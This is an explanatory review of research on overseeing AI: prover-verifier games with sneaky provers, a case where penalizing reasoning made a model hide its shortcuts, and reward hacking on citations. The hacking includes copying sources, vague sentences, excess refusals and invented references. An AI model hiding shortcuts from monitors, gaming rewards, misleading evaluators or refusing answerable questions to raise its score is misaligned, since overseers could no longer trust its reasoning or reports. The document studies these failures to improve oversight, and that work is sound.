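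The game is designed to produce two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from an equally capable prover trained to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if provers could use any strategy, the game would reach a stable outcome exactly when both properties held, though real models can only approximate this.

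Training alternates between the two models. Each round goes as follows:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. A fresh copy of the verifier learns from pairs of these solutions to score the correct one higher.
3. A fresh copy of the prover practices both roles on a separate set of problems, and reinforcement learning raises its reward.
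4. The new prover's solutions, including wrong ones that fooled the verifier, go into the training data for the next verifier.

The prover's reward depends on how convincing its solution is compared with its other attempts at the same problem. Let a be the verifier's score for the solution minus the average score for those attempts. If a is above zero, the reward is a for a solution that fits the prover's role and −a for one that doesn't. If a is zero or below, the reward is −1. The scores in this table are illustrative.

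| Solution | a | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, very convincing | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, slightly convincing | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct solution that the verifier rates unconvincing (−1) than for a wrong one rated slightly convincing (−0.3). Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two prover roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of the errors.

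Under the rule in the table, the sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot. In round 1, when asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after someone sold 60% of them, it rambled about whether relatives had pressured the seller. In round 3, when given the paint problem above, it added up the areas correctly but divided 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that wrong number, which rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each roommate pays $100 instead of $75.

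The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack verifiers from each round. A verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the first round, at least within the 8,000 training steps allowed. One built with a thousandth remained vulnerable until round 4.

The game worked badly when the verifier was much smaller than the prover or the same size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable, and one solution gave a man's age as "385 dollars". An equally large verifier did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Different training settings might have fixed both problems.

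### What people could judge in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that are legible to a small model are also legible to people. They gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. The solutions came from the original model, from the helpful prover after each round, and from a model rewarded only for correct answers.

Rewarding the model only for correct answers made contractors slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

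Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover also solved substantially more problems than the original model. In each round, the test left out about a third of the problems because a prover had either always solved or always failed them in 128 attempts, so it provides little evidence about very easy or very hard problems.

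The evidence on the sneaky prover is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which 10 people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. They caught a fairly high share of the wrong solutions, but the share fell in later rounds. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Only fatigue could explain the fall, since practice should have made people better. The pilot therefore doesn't establish that errors which fool a small verifier also fool people.

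The method also requires problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover, but overseers most need help with claims whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects would make models write legibly about such claims too, but they trained on only one dataset.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

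The loss of accuracy is large. On 100 problems, the legible model makes 40 errors and the other model makes 20. For fewer errors to get through, people would have to miss the legible model's errors less than half as often. For example, if they miss half of the other model's 20 errors, 10 get through, so they would have to miss fewer than a quarter of the legible model's 40. Even then, they would have 20 fewer correct answers to use.

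The tax arises partly because the model uses its written steps to find the answer, and the verifier uses the same steps to check it. Trying a problem several ways may help the model find the right answer, but it gives the verifier more to read. The reward adds to this conflict because it can score a slightly convincing wrong solution above an unconvincing correct one.

Some of the tax may come from the experiment's design. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that learning to write wrong solutions may have interfered with writing correct ones. They also suggest using one model to find the answer and another to explain it, which might reduce or remove the tax.

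### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee tested that idea. They first trained one model, the solver, solely to get correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it saw the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier and translator then took turns training, as in the original game.

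| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator reduced accuracy almost not at all. But the 35-point gap between it and the ordinary game probably overstates how much the game usually reduces accuracy, because Kim and Lee used Llama 2, a small and now old model, and changed several details of the original method. They note that their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score.

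To keep the translation faithful to the solution, the reward requires only that both reach the same final answer. A translation with a different answer earns −2. The answers matched 99.8% of the time on the test problems, but this was easy because the translator's instructions included the solver's answer. The instructions also said to use the same reasoning, but the reward didn't check this, so the translator could invent a new argument for the solver's answer, much as a model can cite a source it never used. This is harmless if the new argument is sound and the overseer only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it would mislead an overseer who wants to know how the solver reached it.

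When the solver is wrong, the translator still has to keep the wrong answer. Ideally, its explanation would make the error easy to see, but the highest reward goes to an explanation that is just slightly more convincing than average. The reward falls as an above-average explanation of a wrong answer becomes more convincing, and every below-average explanation earns −2, which is lower still.

One of Kim and Lee's examples shows why it may not be enough for a small model to be able to check an answer. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then gave the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky version showed the same steps and gave 126. Kim and Lee describe the translator's answer as shorter and more direct, but it left out the only step that distinguishes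 the right answer from the wrong one. Most adults can add 42 and 126 themselves, but a similar gap in a harder proof could take a long time to fill.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations more accurately or quickly, and they list human studies as future work. The decoupled game removed most of the accuracy loss in one small experiment, but nobody has shown that it still helps human checkers.

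### Machine-checked proof

A small neural network can learn to spot errors, but a prover that searches for its weaknesses may still fool it. A proof checker is much harder to fool. In a language such as Lean, the model writes a precise statement and a proof, and the checker tests every step against fixed rules. The overseer doesn't have to read the proof, even if it runs to thousands of lines.

In the game's terms, the proof checker is sound by design, apart from bugs in its code, so persuasive wording can't raise the score of an invalid proof. Completeness is harder because the model has to spell out every step that a human reader would accept without explanation. The legibility tax is mostly the extra work of writing the proof formally.

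The overseer still has to check that the formal statement means what was intended. Suppose someone wants proof that a program sorts lists, but the statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, and a proof that it does would pass. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, including any repeats.

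Some errors are harder to see because the notation looks familiar. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a statement that uses subtraction may be true for a reason its writer didn't intend. The overseer should check definitions just as carefully and confirm that the proof doesn't rely on added assumptions or placeholders for missing steps. It also helps to test the statement on small cases. For example, checking whether the sorting statement accepts an empty output for the list 3, 1, 2 reveals the mistake immediately.

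If the model writes both the statement and the proof, training can reward it for proving something easier than what the user asked. It is safer for a person to settle the statement before the model starts the proof. Carefully reading a ten-line statement is still far less work than reading a long proof.

Formal proof works best for mathematics and precisely specified programs. It can show that the answer of $75 each follows from the numbers in the paint problem, but it can't show that a gallon of this paint covers 400 square feet, so that premise still needs a source.

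### When training changes what the reasoning reveals

Overseers also read a model's reasoning to check for shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on this reasoning could teach a model to hide its intent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which such pressure made shortcuts harder to see.

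In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

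In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The size of the effect may differ for other models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so Gemini models might more easily leave things out.

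Google's result also supports using a separate translator. Training can reward the translator for clear explanations without putting any pressure on the solver's reasoning, which overseers can continue to monitor for shortcuts. But overseers must be able to read that reasoning, and in the OpenAI experiment, rewarding only correct answers eventually made the solver's reasoning largely unintelligible.

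## How rewards for citations are gamed and which corrections hold

Google's accidental penalty reduced how often its model mentioned shortcuts, but not how often it took them. A reward for citations can fail in the same way, because training reinforces whatever raises the score most easily, which may not be finding a better source. Adding references may be enough to raise the score if raters rarely open them, and copying the source works well if an automatic checker compares sentences with their sources.

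### What votes teach about citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 12,652 votes from a public website where users asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the better one. The study estimated how features of an answer related to its chance of winning. A coefficient of zero means no relationship, and a coefficient of 0.27 means that an answer one unit ahead on that feature beats an otherwise equal rival about 57% of the time.

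For about 800 conversations, a model read the cited pages and labeled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. A reward model trained on these votes would reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one.

The votes don't prove that irrelevant citations persuaded anyone. Systems that drew on more search results also cited more sources, so some users may have been voting for a more thorough search. Some of the pages counted as irrelevant covered a related topic or said almost what the answer claimed, so a user who opened one might reasonably have been satisfied.

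Researchers voted differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, collected more than 20,000 votes on answers to questions about scientific papers. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154. Suppose a model adds citations carelessly and a share p of them support their claims. If each citation counts equally on both scales, the gain is proportional to

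0.155p − 0.154(1 − p),

which is positive only if about half of the citations are good. With the Search Arena coefficients, adding citations pays even if none of them are.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, adjusting for the length and content of the answers. When an answer's lead in number of citations was one standard deviation larger, its chance of winning was 3.5 percentage points lower. The same increase in the variety of its citations went with a chance 1.8 points higher. They measured variety as

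H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + ... + pₙ log₂ pₙ),

where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers score 2, and four citations to one paper score 0. Eight citations spread evenly over four papers also score 2, so at a fixed level of variety, a higher count often means citing the same papers again. This may be why the original SciArena analysis, which did not separate count from variety, found a slight preference for more citations (0.039).

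The researchers may have voted differently because they knew the subject or because they could open the sources, although neither analysis shows how often they did. The answers also differed. In SciArena, both models received the same 30 passages and wrote in the same plain format, so extra citations did not indicate a better search. SciArena also put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, while Search Arena separated them. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

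Ding and colleagues' randomized experiment is better evidence about ordinary users than the Search Arena result, and it found that random citations raised trust only slightly, if at all. I would therefore treat the Search Arena result as a warning about training on casual votes, not as proof that people can't tell good citations from bad ones. A developer who wants to use votes to reward good citations should collect the votes from people who know the subject and have the sources open.

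Replacing human judges with models does not solve the problem. Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same answers without seeing the sources. The models favored varied citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation, but differed in how they treated the number of citations. Skywork, the only one that its developers had trained to judge answers, lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points for each standard deviation of extra citations, while two others showed no significant preference. A model trained against such judges could benefit from citing many different sources once each, whether or not they fit the answer.

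Developers can also use people's votes to train a model on which sentences need a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences was more in need of a citation. People chose medical sentences most often, and they chose sentences with numbers more often than any of the 11 models tested did. Training on these choices brought three of five models closer to people's preferences but made Llama 70B, the largest of the Llama models, slightly worse. A reward based on such choices could stop a model from citing only the claims that are easiest to source, but it does not measure whether the source supports the claim.

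### Do rewards cause invented citations?

A model can also raise the number of citations by inventing them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether training encourages this. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

The test used 900 questions about US federal court cases, academic papers and medical research. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but obscure ones and a third for works that do not exist. Naboulsi put them to 12 open checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. They came from three model families, each with four stages:

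1. The base model has learned only to predict text.
2. After supervised fine-tuning, it has also learned to imitate example answers.
3. After preference training, it has learned to favor the better of two answers.
4. The final stage is the released model.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four conditions: with no added instruction, with a request for at least two academic citations, with a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and with a request for a longer answer that did not mention sources. Programs looked up the citations in databases, and a model with web search rechecked any left unconfirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation.

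| | No further instruction | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% fabricated | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Later stages | 34.2% fabricated | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, which is the study's main result. Length does not explain the difference, because the later-stage models fabricated 28 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a longer answer. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points. The rise after training was almost the same, but the fall among base models nearly disappeared because one new checkpoint, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

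The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates do not show that they were more honest. In the OLMo-2 family, 5.3% of the base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of the released model's.

Training also raised fabrication overall. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Each stage multiplied the odds of fabrication on well-known works by about 2.4, and the extra factor for obscure works was 1.09, well within chance. This didn't support Naboulsi's prediction that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where a good citation exists but the model probably can't recall it. The test used 12 checkpoints and had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 checkpoints, that chance rose to 83%, and the extra factor was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction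 from the prediction.

The study can't show that rewards cause fabrication, because Naboulsi compared finished checkpoints and did not change the reward during training. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions. If a model without search is told to cite two papers and can't recall any, it can follow the instruction only by inventing them. The timing also fits this explanation, since most of the rise had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the model copies examples and no rater scores its answers. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base model after that stage and 17 times after preference training.

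The study counts an answer as fabricated if any of its citations is fake, which also makes the effect of asking for citations look larger. If each citation has a 40% chance of being fake, an answer with two citations has a 64% chance of counting as fabricated. In the 15-checkpoint analysis, adjusting for the number of citations cut the main effect from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. The adjustment may remove too much, because citing more is part of how the models responded to the request. The fabrication rates are also rough. In a hand-labeled sample, the checking process found 78% of the fabricated citations, and its most common mistake was to call a real one fake.

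Naboulsi then showed that a simple reward could favor the models that fabricate more. A small preference model scored answers on only four features: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the cited authors and venues looked. It scored the released OLMo-2 model's answer above the base model's in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that share fell to 51.6%, close to chance. Counting citations is therefore enough to produce the preference, but the study did not examine any reward model that developers had used.

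As Naboulsi recounts, Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators even though nobody had trained them to do so. A detector trained on deliberately misleading models failed to recognize the unintended kind. This is a reason for caution about verifiers that learn from sneaky provers, since a model that drifts into misleading people may make different kinds of errors.

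### Why copying raises the score

An automatic checker that compares every sentence with its source avoids some of these problems, because adding references does not make an unsupported sentence pass. But it creates an incentive to copy the source. Pham and colleagues studied a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that the supplied passages support.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which the model copied n_c and wrote n_a itself. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of the model's own sentences that it accepts. The reward is

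R = (n_c·s_c + n_a·s_a) / n.

If ρ = n_c / n is the share of sentences that are copied, this becomes

R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a
R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

When the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model writes itself, the model can raise its reward by copying more, without making its own sentences any more reliable.

On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, the open 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B had an average score before training of 0.958 for copied sentences (s_c) and 0.847 for other sentences (s_a). Copying half the sentences in an answer would therefore raise its average score from 0.847 to 0.903. On ELI5 questions, the gap between s_c and s_a was 0.209 instead of 0.111, so copying raised the score almost twice as much. But copying is least useful to the reader on those questions, because their passages seldom contain a ready-made answer.

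Copied sentences are better supported. In a separate collection of answers that people labeled, 1.9% of copied sentences contained an error, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. A model that copies more may be an improvement for a lawyer who needs the exact words of a contract. Copying is gaming when the reward is meant to make the model's explanations more reliable and the model stops explaining instead.

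### Penalties that move the problem

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, first alone, then with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and then with a penalty for copying as well. Both penalties are common safeguards. They set the copying penalty just high enough that, by the formula above, a copied sentence would earn no more reward than one the model had written.

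| On ASQA | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With drift and copy penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

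A sentence is "empty" here if the checker would accept it after reading only the question. For example, if someone asks when a song came out, "The song was released" needs no evidence. The column gives the share of empty sentences among the supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

With the reward alone, the model achieved a nearly perfect score by copying most of its words and writing very short answers, which contained far fewer of the requested facts. The drift penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Adding the copy penalty greatly reduced copying, but the model declined almost two-thirds of the questions. Its reward averaged 92%, which was possible only if the checker accepted most of those refusals as supported statements.

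Across all the models and question sets tested with the copy penalty, 47% of refusals were wrong, because the passages contained at least a partial answer.

A reward without penalties can lead a model to write vague sentences instead of copying. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, learned to write sentences such as "A film was made." It copied only 4.6% of its words and its reward was 99.8%, but its answers contained the correct facts 0.5% of the time. A developer who monitored only copying and the reward would have thought this model was excellent.

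Balancing the training data did not remove the incentive either. When the researchers used a method that learns from pairs of answers, and kept only pairs with about equal amounts of copying, copying still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. The checker also accepts close paraphrases more often than loose ones. Among sentences that two of the models wrote themselves, it accepted 91.4% of those most similar to the source and 74.8% of those least similar in the samples tested.

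### Credit for the model's own sentences

Part of the problem is that GRPO reinforces a high-scoring answer as a whole, including any copied or empty sentences in it. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the useful, supported sentences that the models wrote themselves, counting only sentences whose probability it would have changed, so the training signal hardly distinguished the two.

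Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit, which scores each sentence separately:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, and software splits them into sentences.
2. A sentence earns nothing if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages.
3. The checker reads each remaining sentence with only the question. If it accepts the sentence, the sentence is empty and earns nothing.
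4. The checker reads the remaining sentences with the passages and gives the probability p that the passages support each one. If p is above 0.5, the credit is 1 − ln p / ln 0.5. Otherwise it is 0.
5. Training compares each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in the eight answers. It makes sentences above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

In an invented example, someone asks, "When did the Tarn Mill Bridge open, and for how long could trucks use it?" The passage reads, "The Tarn Mill Bridge opened in 1931 and closed to trucks in 1978." One of eight answers has three sentences. Suppose the average credit across the eight answers is 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.40.

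| Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarn Mill Bridge opened in 1931 and closed to trucks in 1978. | Copied | 0 | (0 − 0.40) / 0.40 = −1.0 |
| The bridge opened, and trucks could use it. | Empty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Trucks could use it for 47 years. | Supported, p = 0.9 | 0.85 | (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.40 = +1.1 |

The ordinary reward would give this answer a perfect score and reinforce all three sentences. Authored-Sentence Credit reinforces only the third, which works out the length of time trucks could use the bridge.

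The researchers tested the method on four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of questions, for 20 combinations. In the median combination, the share of the model's own sentences that lacked support fell by 38%, and the number with support rose by 46%. The older methods also reduced errors, by 31% to 36%, but nearly always because the models copied more, wrote less, wrote emptier sentences or refused more often. The difference is clear in Qwen3.5-9B's results, averaged over the five sets of questions.

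| | Own sentences without support | Supported own sentences per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% | 2.2 | 4.9% |
| Drift penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 23.3% |
| Drift and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.2 | 79.7% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 0.2% |

The copy penalty had the lowest error rate because the model seldom answered. Authored-Sentence Credit was the only method that reduced errors and produced more supported sentences in every combination.

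Both of the new tests were necessary. Without the test for copying, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33.3% of its words instead of 22.2%. Without the test for empty sentences, its error rate on one set of expert questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Human checks support the result but suggest a smaller improvement. On 250 ELI5 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, people judged 33.2% of sampled sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. That is a reduction of about 25%, compared with the 38% reduction the automatic judge found for the same model and question set. With that many sentences still unsupported, a reader would still need to check them.

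People also compared 75 pairs of whole answers. They preferred the trained model's answer in 22 pairs and the original model's in 12, with the rest tied. Two model judges rated the answers about equal. Unlike the other corrections, this method does not seem to make answers worse, but the evidence that readers find them better is weak.

The method gives no credit for refusing, even when the passages don't answer the question, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined. In 181 comparisons between such an answer and the original model's refusal, the answer won only about a third of the time. The method needs a separate reward for declining when the evidence is missing.

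The copying test also checks only for matching words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own sentence. The trained models did not exploit this weakness much, and they wrote fewer near-copies than before in 17 of the 20 combinations. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might exploit it more. Pham and colleagues ran each of the older methods only once per model, so some of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

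A bigger limitation for oversight is that the answers didn't cite specific passages. The models were instructed not to write citation markers, and the checker compared each sentence with all the passages together, so a model could do well without being able to point a reader to the right passage. Training models to cite passages as well would require checking each sentence against only the passage it cites. The copying test should also ignore quotes attached as evidence, because they must match the source exactly. Even with these changes, the reward would not show whether the model had used the passage to write the sentence or attached it afterwards.

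### How often to audit

Automatic rewards will probably always miss some bad citations. DR Tulu's reward, for example, gives 0.4 to an answer whose citations are all real but irrelevant. A developer can have people check a random sample and penalize the failures. How many they need to check depends on the size of the penalty.

Suppose that leaving out a pointer earns 0, an unchecked bad pointer earns 1, and one that an auditor catches costs P. If auditors check a share a of pointers and recognize every bad one, a bad pointer earns on average

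(1 − a) − aP = 1 − a(1 + P).

This is below zero when

a > 1 / (1 + P).

With a penalty of P = 9, padding no longer raises the expected reward once people audit more than 10% of pointers. If auditors catch only a share d of the bad pointers they check, the required audit rate rises to 1 / (d(1 + P)).

| Penalty P | Audit rate needed if auditors catch every bad pointer | If they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
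| 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 17% |
| 19 | 5% | 8% |

This example has not been tested as a training method, and it assumes the model can't predict which pointers people will check. The required audit rate rises if the model is penalized for leaving a claim uncited. If a missing pointer lowers the reward by 1 and P is 9, people have to audit more than 20% of pointers, because a pointer that earns slightly less than 0 is still better than none.

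Setting a huge penalty and auditing very rarely would make the training signal very noisy. With a penalty of 99, an audit rate just above 1% is enough to deter bad pointers on average, but a model could add 100 of them and still have about a 37% chance that nobody checks any.

Large penalties also reduce the reward for good pointers when auditors make mistakes. If auditors wrongly reject a share f of the good pointers they check, a good pointer earns 1 − af(1 + P) on average, where a is the audit rate and P is the penalty. With a penalty of 19, an audit rate of 50% and f = 10%, a good pointer earns 0, so the model has no reason to cite anything. If the audit rate drops to 10%, a good pointer earns 0.8, and the penalty still deters padding even if auditors catch only 60% of bad pointers.

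How much a developer can audit depends on the form of the pointers. Auditing 10% of 10,000 pointers means 1,000 checks. At the illustrative times used earlier, those checks take a little over 8 hours if the pointers are exact quotes and about 67 hours if they are links to whole pages.

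## Finding out whether the model used the source it cites

An auditor who opens a cited passage can judge whether it supports the claim, but not whether the model used it. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a "faithful" citation: the system must have retrieved the cited document, the document must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. An auditor can check the first two by looking, but the third takes an experiment. For example, a citation for Berlin as Germany's capital looks the same whether the model took the answer from the document or from its training.

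Their definition suggests two tests. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or find another basis for it. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to cite retrieved documents. They copied a short phrase from the model's answer, added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random and 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

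Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They gave it five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with one citation. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and supported the claim.

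This shows that the citation followed matching words. The model may still have read the name in passage 1 and then picked the citation carelessly, so the result doesn't show that it answered from memory. A citation that stays put doesn't prove that the model used the source either, since the original passage may be the best match for an answer the model already knew. The test therefore measures how easily a citation moves, not the share of cited sources that the model ignored.

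Khan and Bhuyan's main improvement was a control that ran the same test with nothing planted. This control matters most when the model already cites the altered passage for a different sentence. Suppose the model cites passage 2 for its first sentence, and the experimenter plants words from the second sentence in that passage. If any later citation of passage 2 counts as a success, the original citation for the first sentence will count too.

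| Questions | Citation moved to a previously uncited passage | Passage cited elsewhere: still cited after planting | Same passage, nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 84.1% | 100% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 78.9% | 100% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 82.0% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 89.6% | 100% |

The last column shows that planting words made the model less likely to cite those passages at all, so the 79% to 90% in the third column is not evidence of very frequent post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had planted, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

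The control doesn't change the rates in the second column. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always chose its most likely next word, so it would give its original answer, which had not cited that passage for that claim. The first three sets of questions, which use Wikipedia, together give 145 moved citations out of 1,123, or about one in eight. The rate is much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers. That is a reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of the model.

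### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. Their training rewarded correct final answers, and R-Search's also rewarded steps in its search. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model. R-Search was slightly worse on all four sets of questions, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

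The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. A fall that large would have halved the rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and was impossible on RAGTruth, where the rate started below 7 points. Training could have cut the rate by a quarter without the study detecting it.

Developers had also trained the agents to search repeatedly, but here the agents received five fixed passages and could not search. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, so the models' rates come from somewhat different sets of answers. All four models had about 7 billion parameters, and the planted words always came at the end of the passage. Larger agents that run their own searches might behave differently.

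### Changing the fact itself

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used the other test. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and that it had answered from memory if it gave the original.

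When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model answered 1967 and cited them. The answer is wrong, but the citation correctly identifies its source. When the passages put the start of the Seljuk Empire in 1866, the same model gave the correct date, 1037, but cited passages that no longer contained it.

Across six open models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same rate as for answers from the passages.

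The rate depends on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting a date that is 150 years off may just be good judgment. The model may also have relied on the original passage and fallen back on memory only when the edited one looked wrong, which Wallat and colleagues' first condition explicitly allows. The smallest change is therefore the fairest test. Qwen2.5-14B often detected larger changes. At the middle setting, about a quarter of its answers repeated the false date but also gave the true one and questioned the source.

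Small mistakes in editing the passages can distort the result. At first, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true date in a title and appear to remember it. When they also edited the titles and dropped questions that contained the date, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B appeared to answer from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at telling remembered answers from those taken from the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes. That is true in ordinary use, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because the edits had removed the true number from every passage and left remembered answers without support. For Qwen2.5-7B, a simple search for the number in the cited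 passages would have caught all 35 remembered answers. The result mainly shows that these checkers were bad at noticing wrong numbers.

### Removing passages

A simpler test is to delete a passage and see whether the answer changes, which is also the idea behind *SelfCite*'s training reward. But if two passages give the same date, deleting either one may not change the answer, even though the model used both. The model may also be able to give the date from memory. Abbas and colleagues compared scores from removing one passage at a time with the results of their editing test. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, the scores ranked the pair correctly only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

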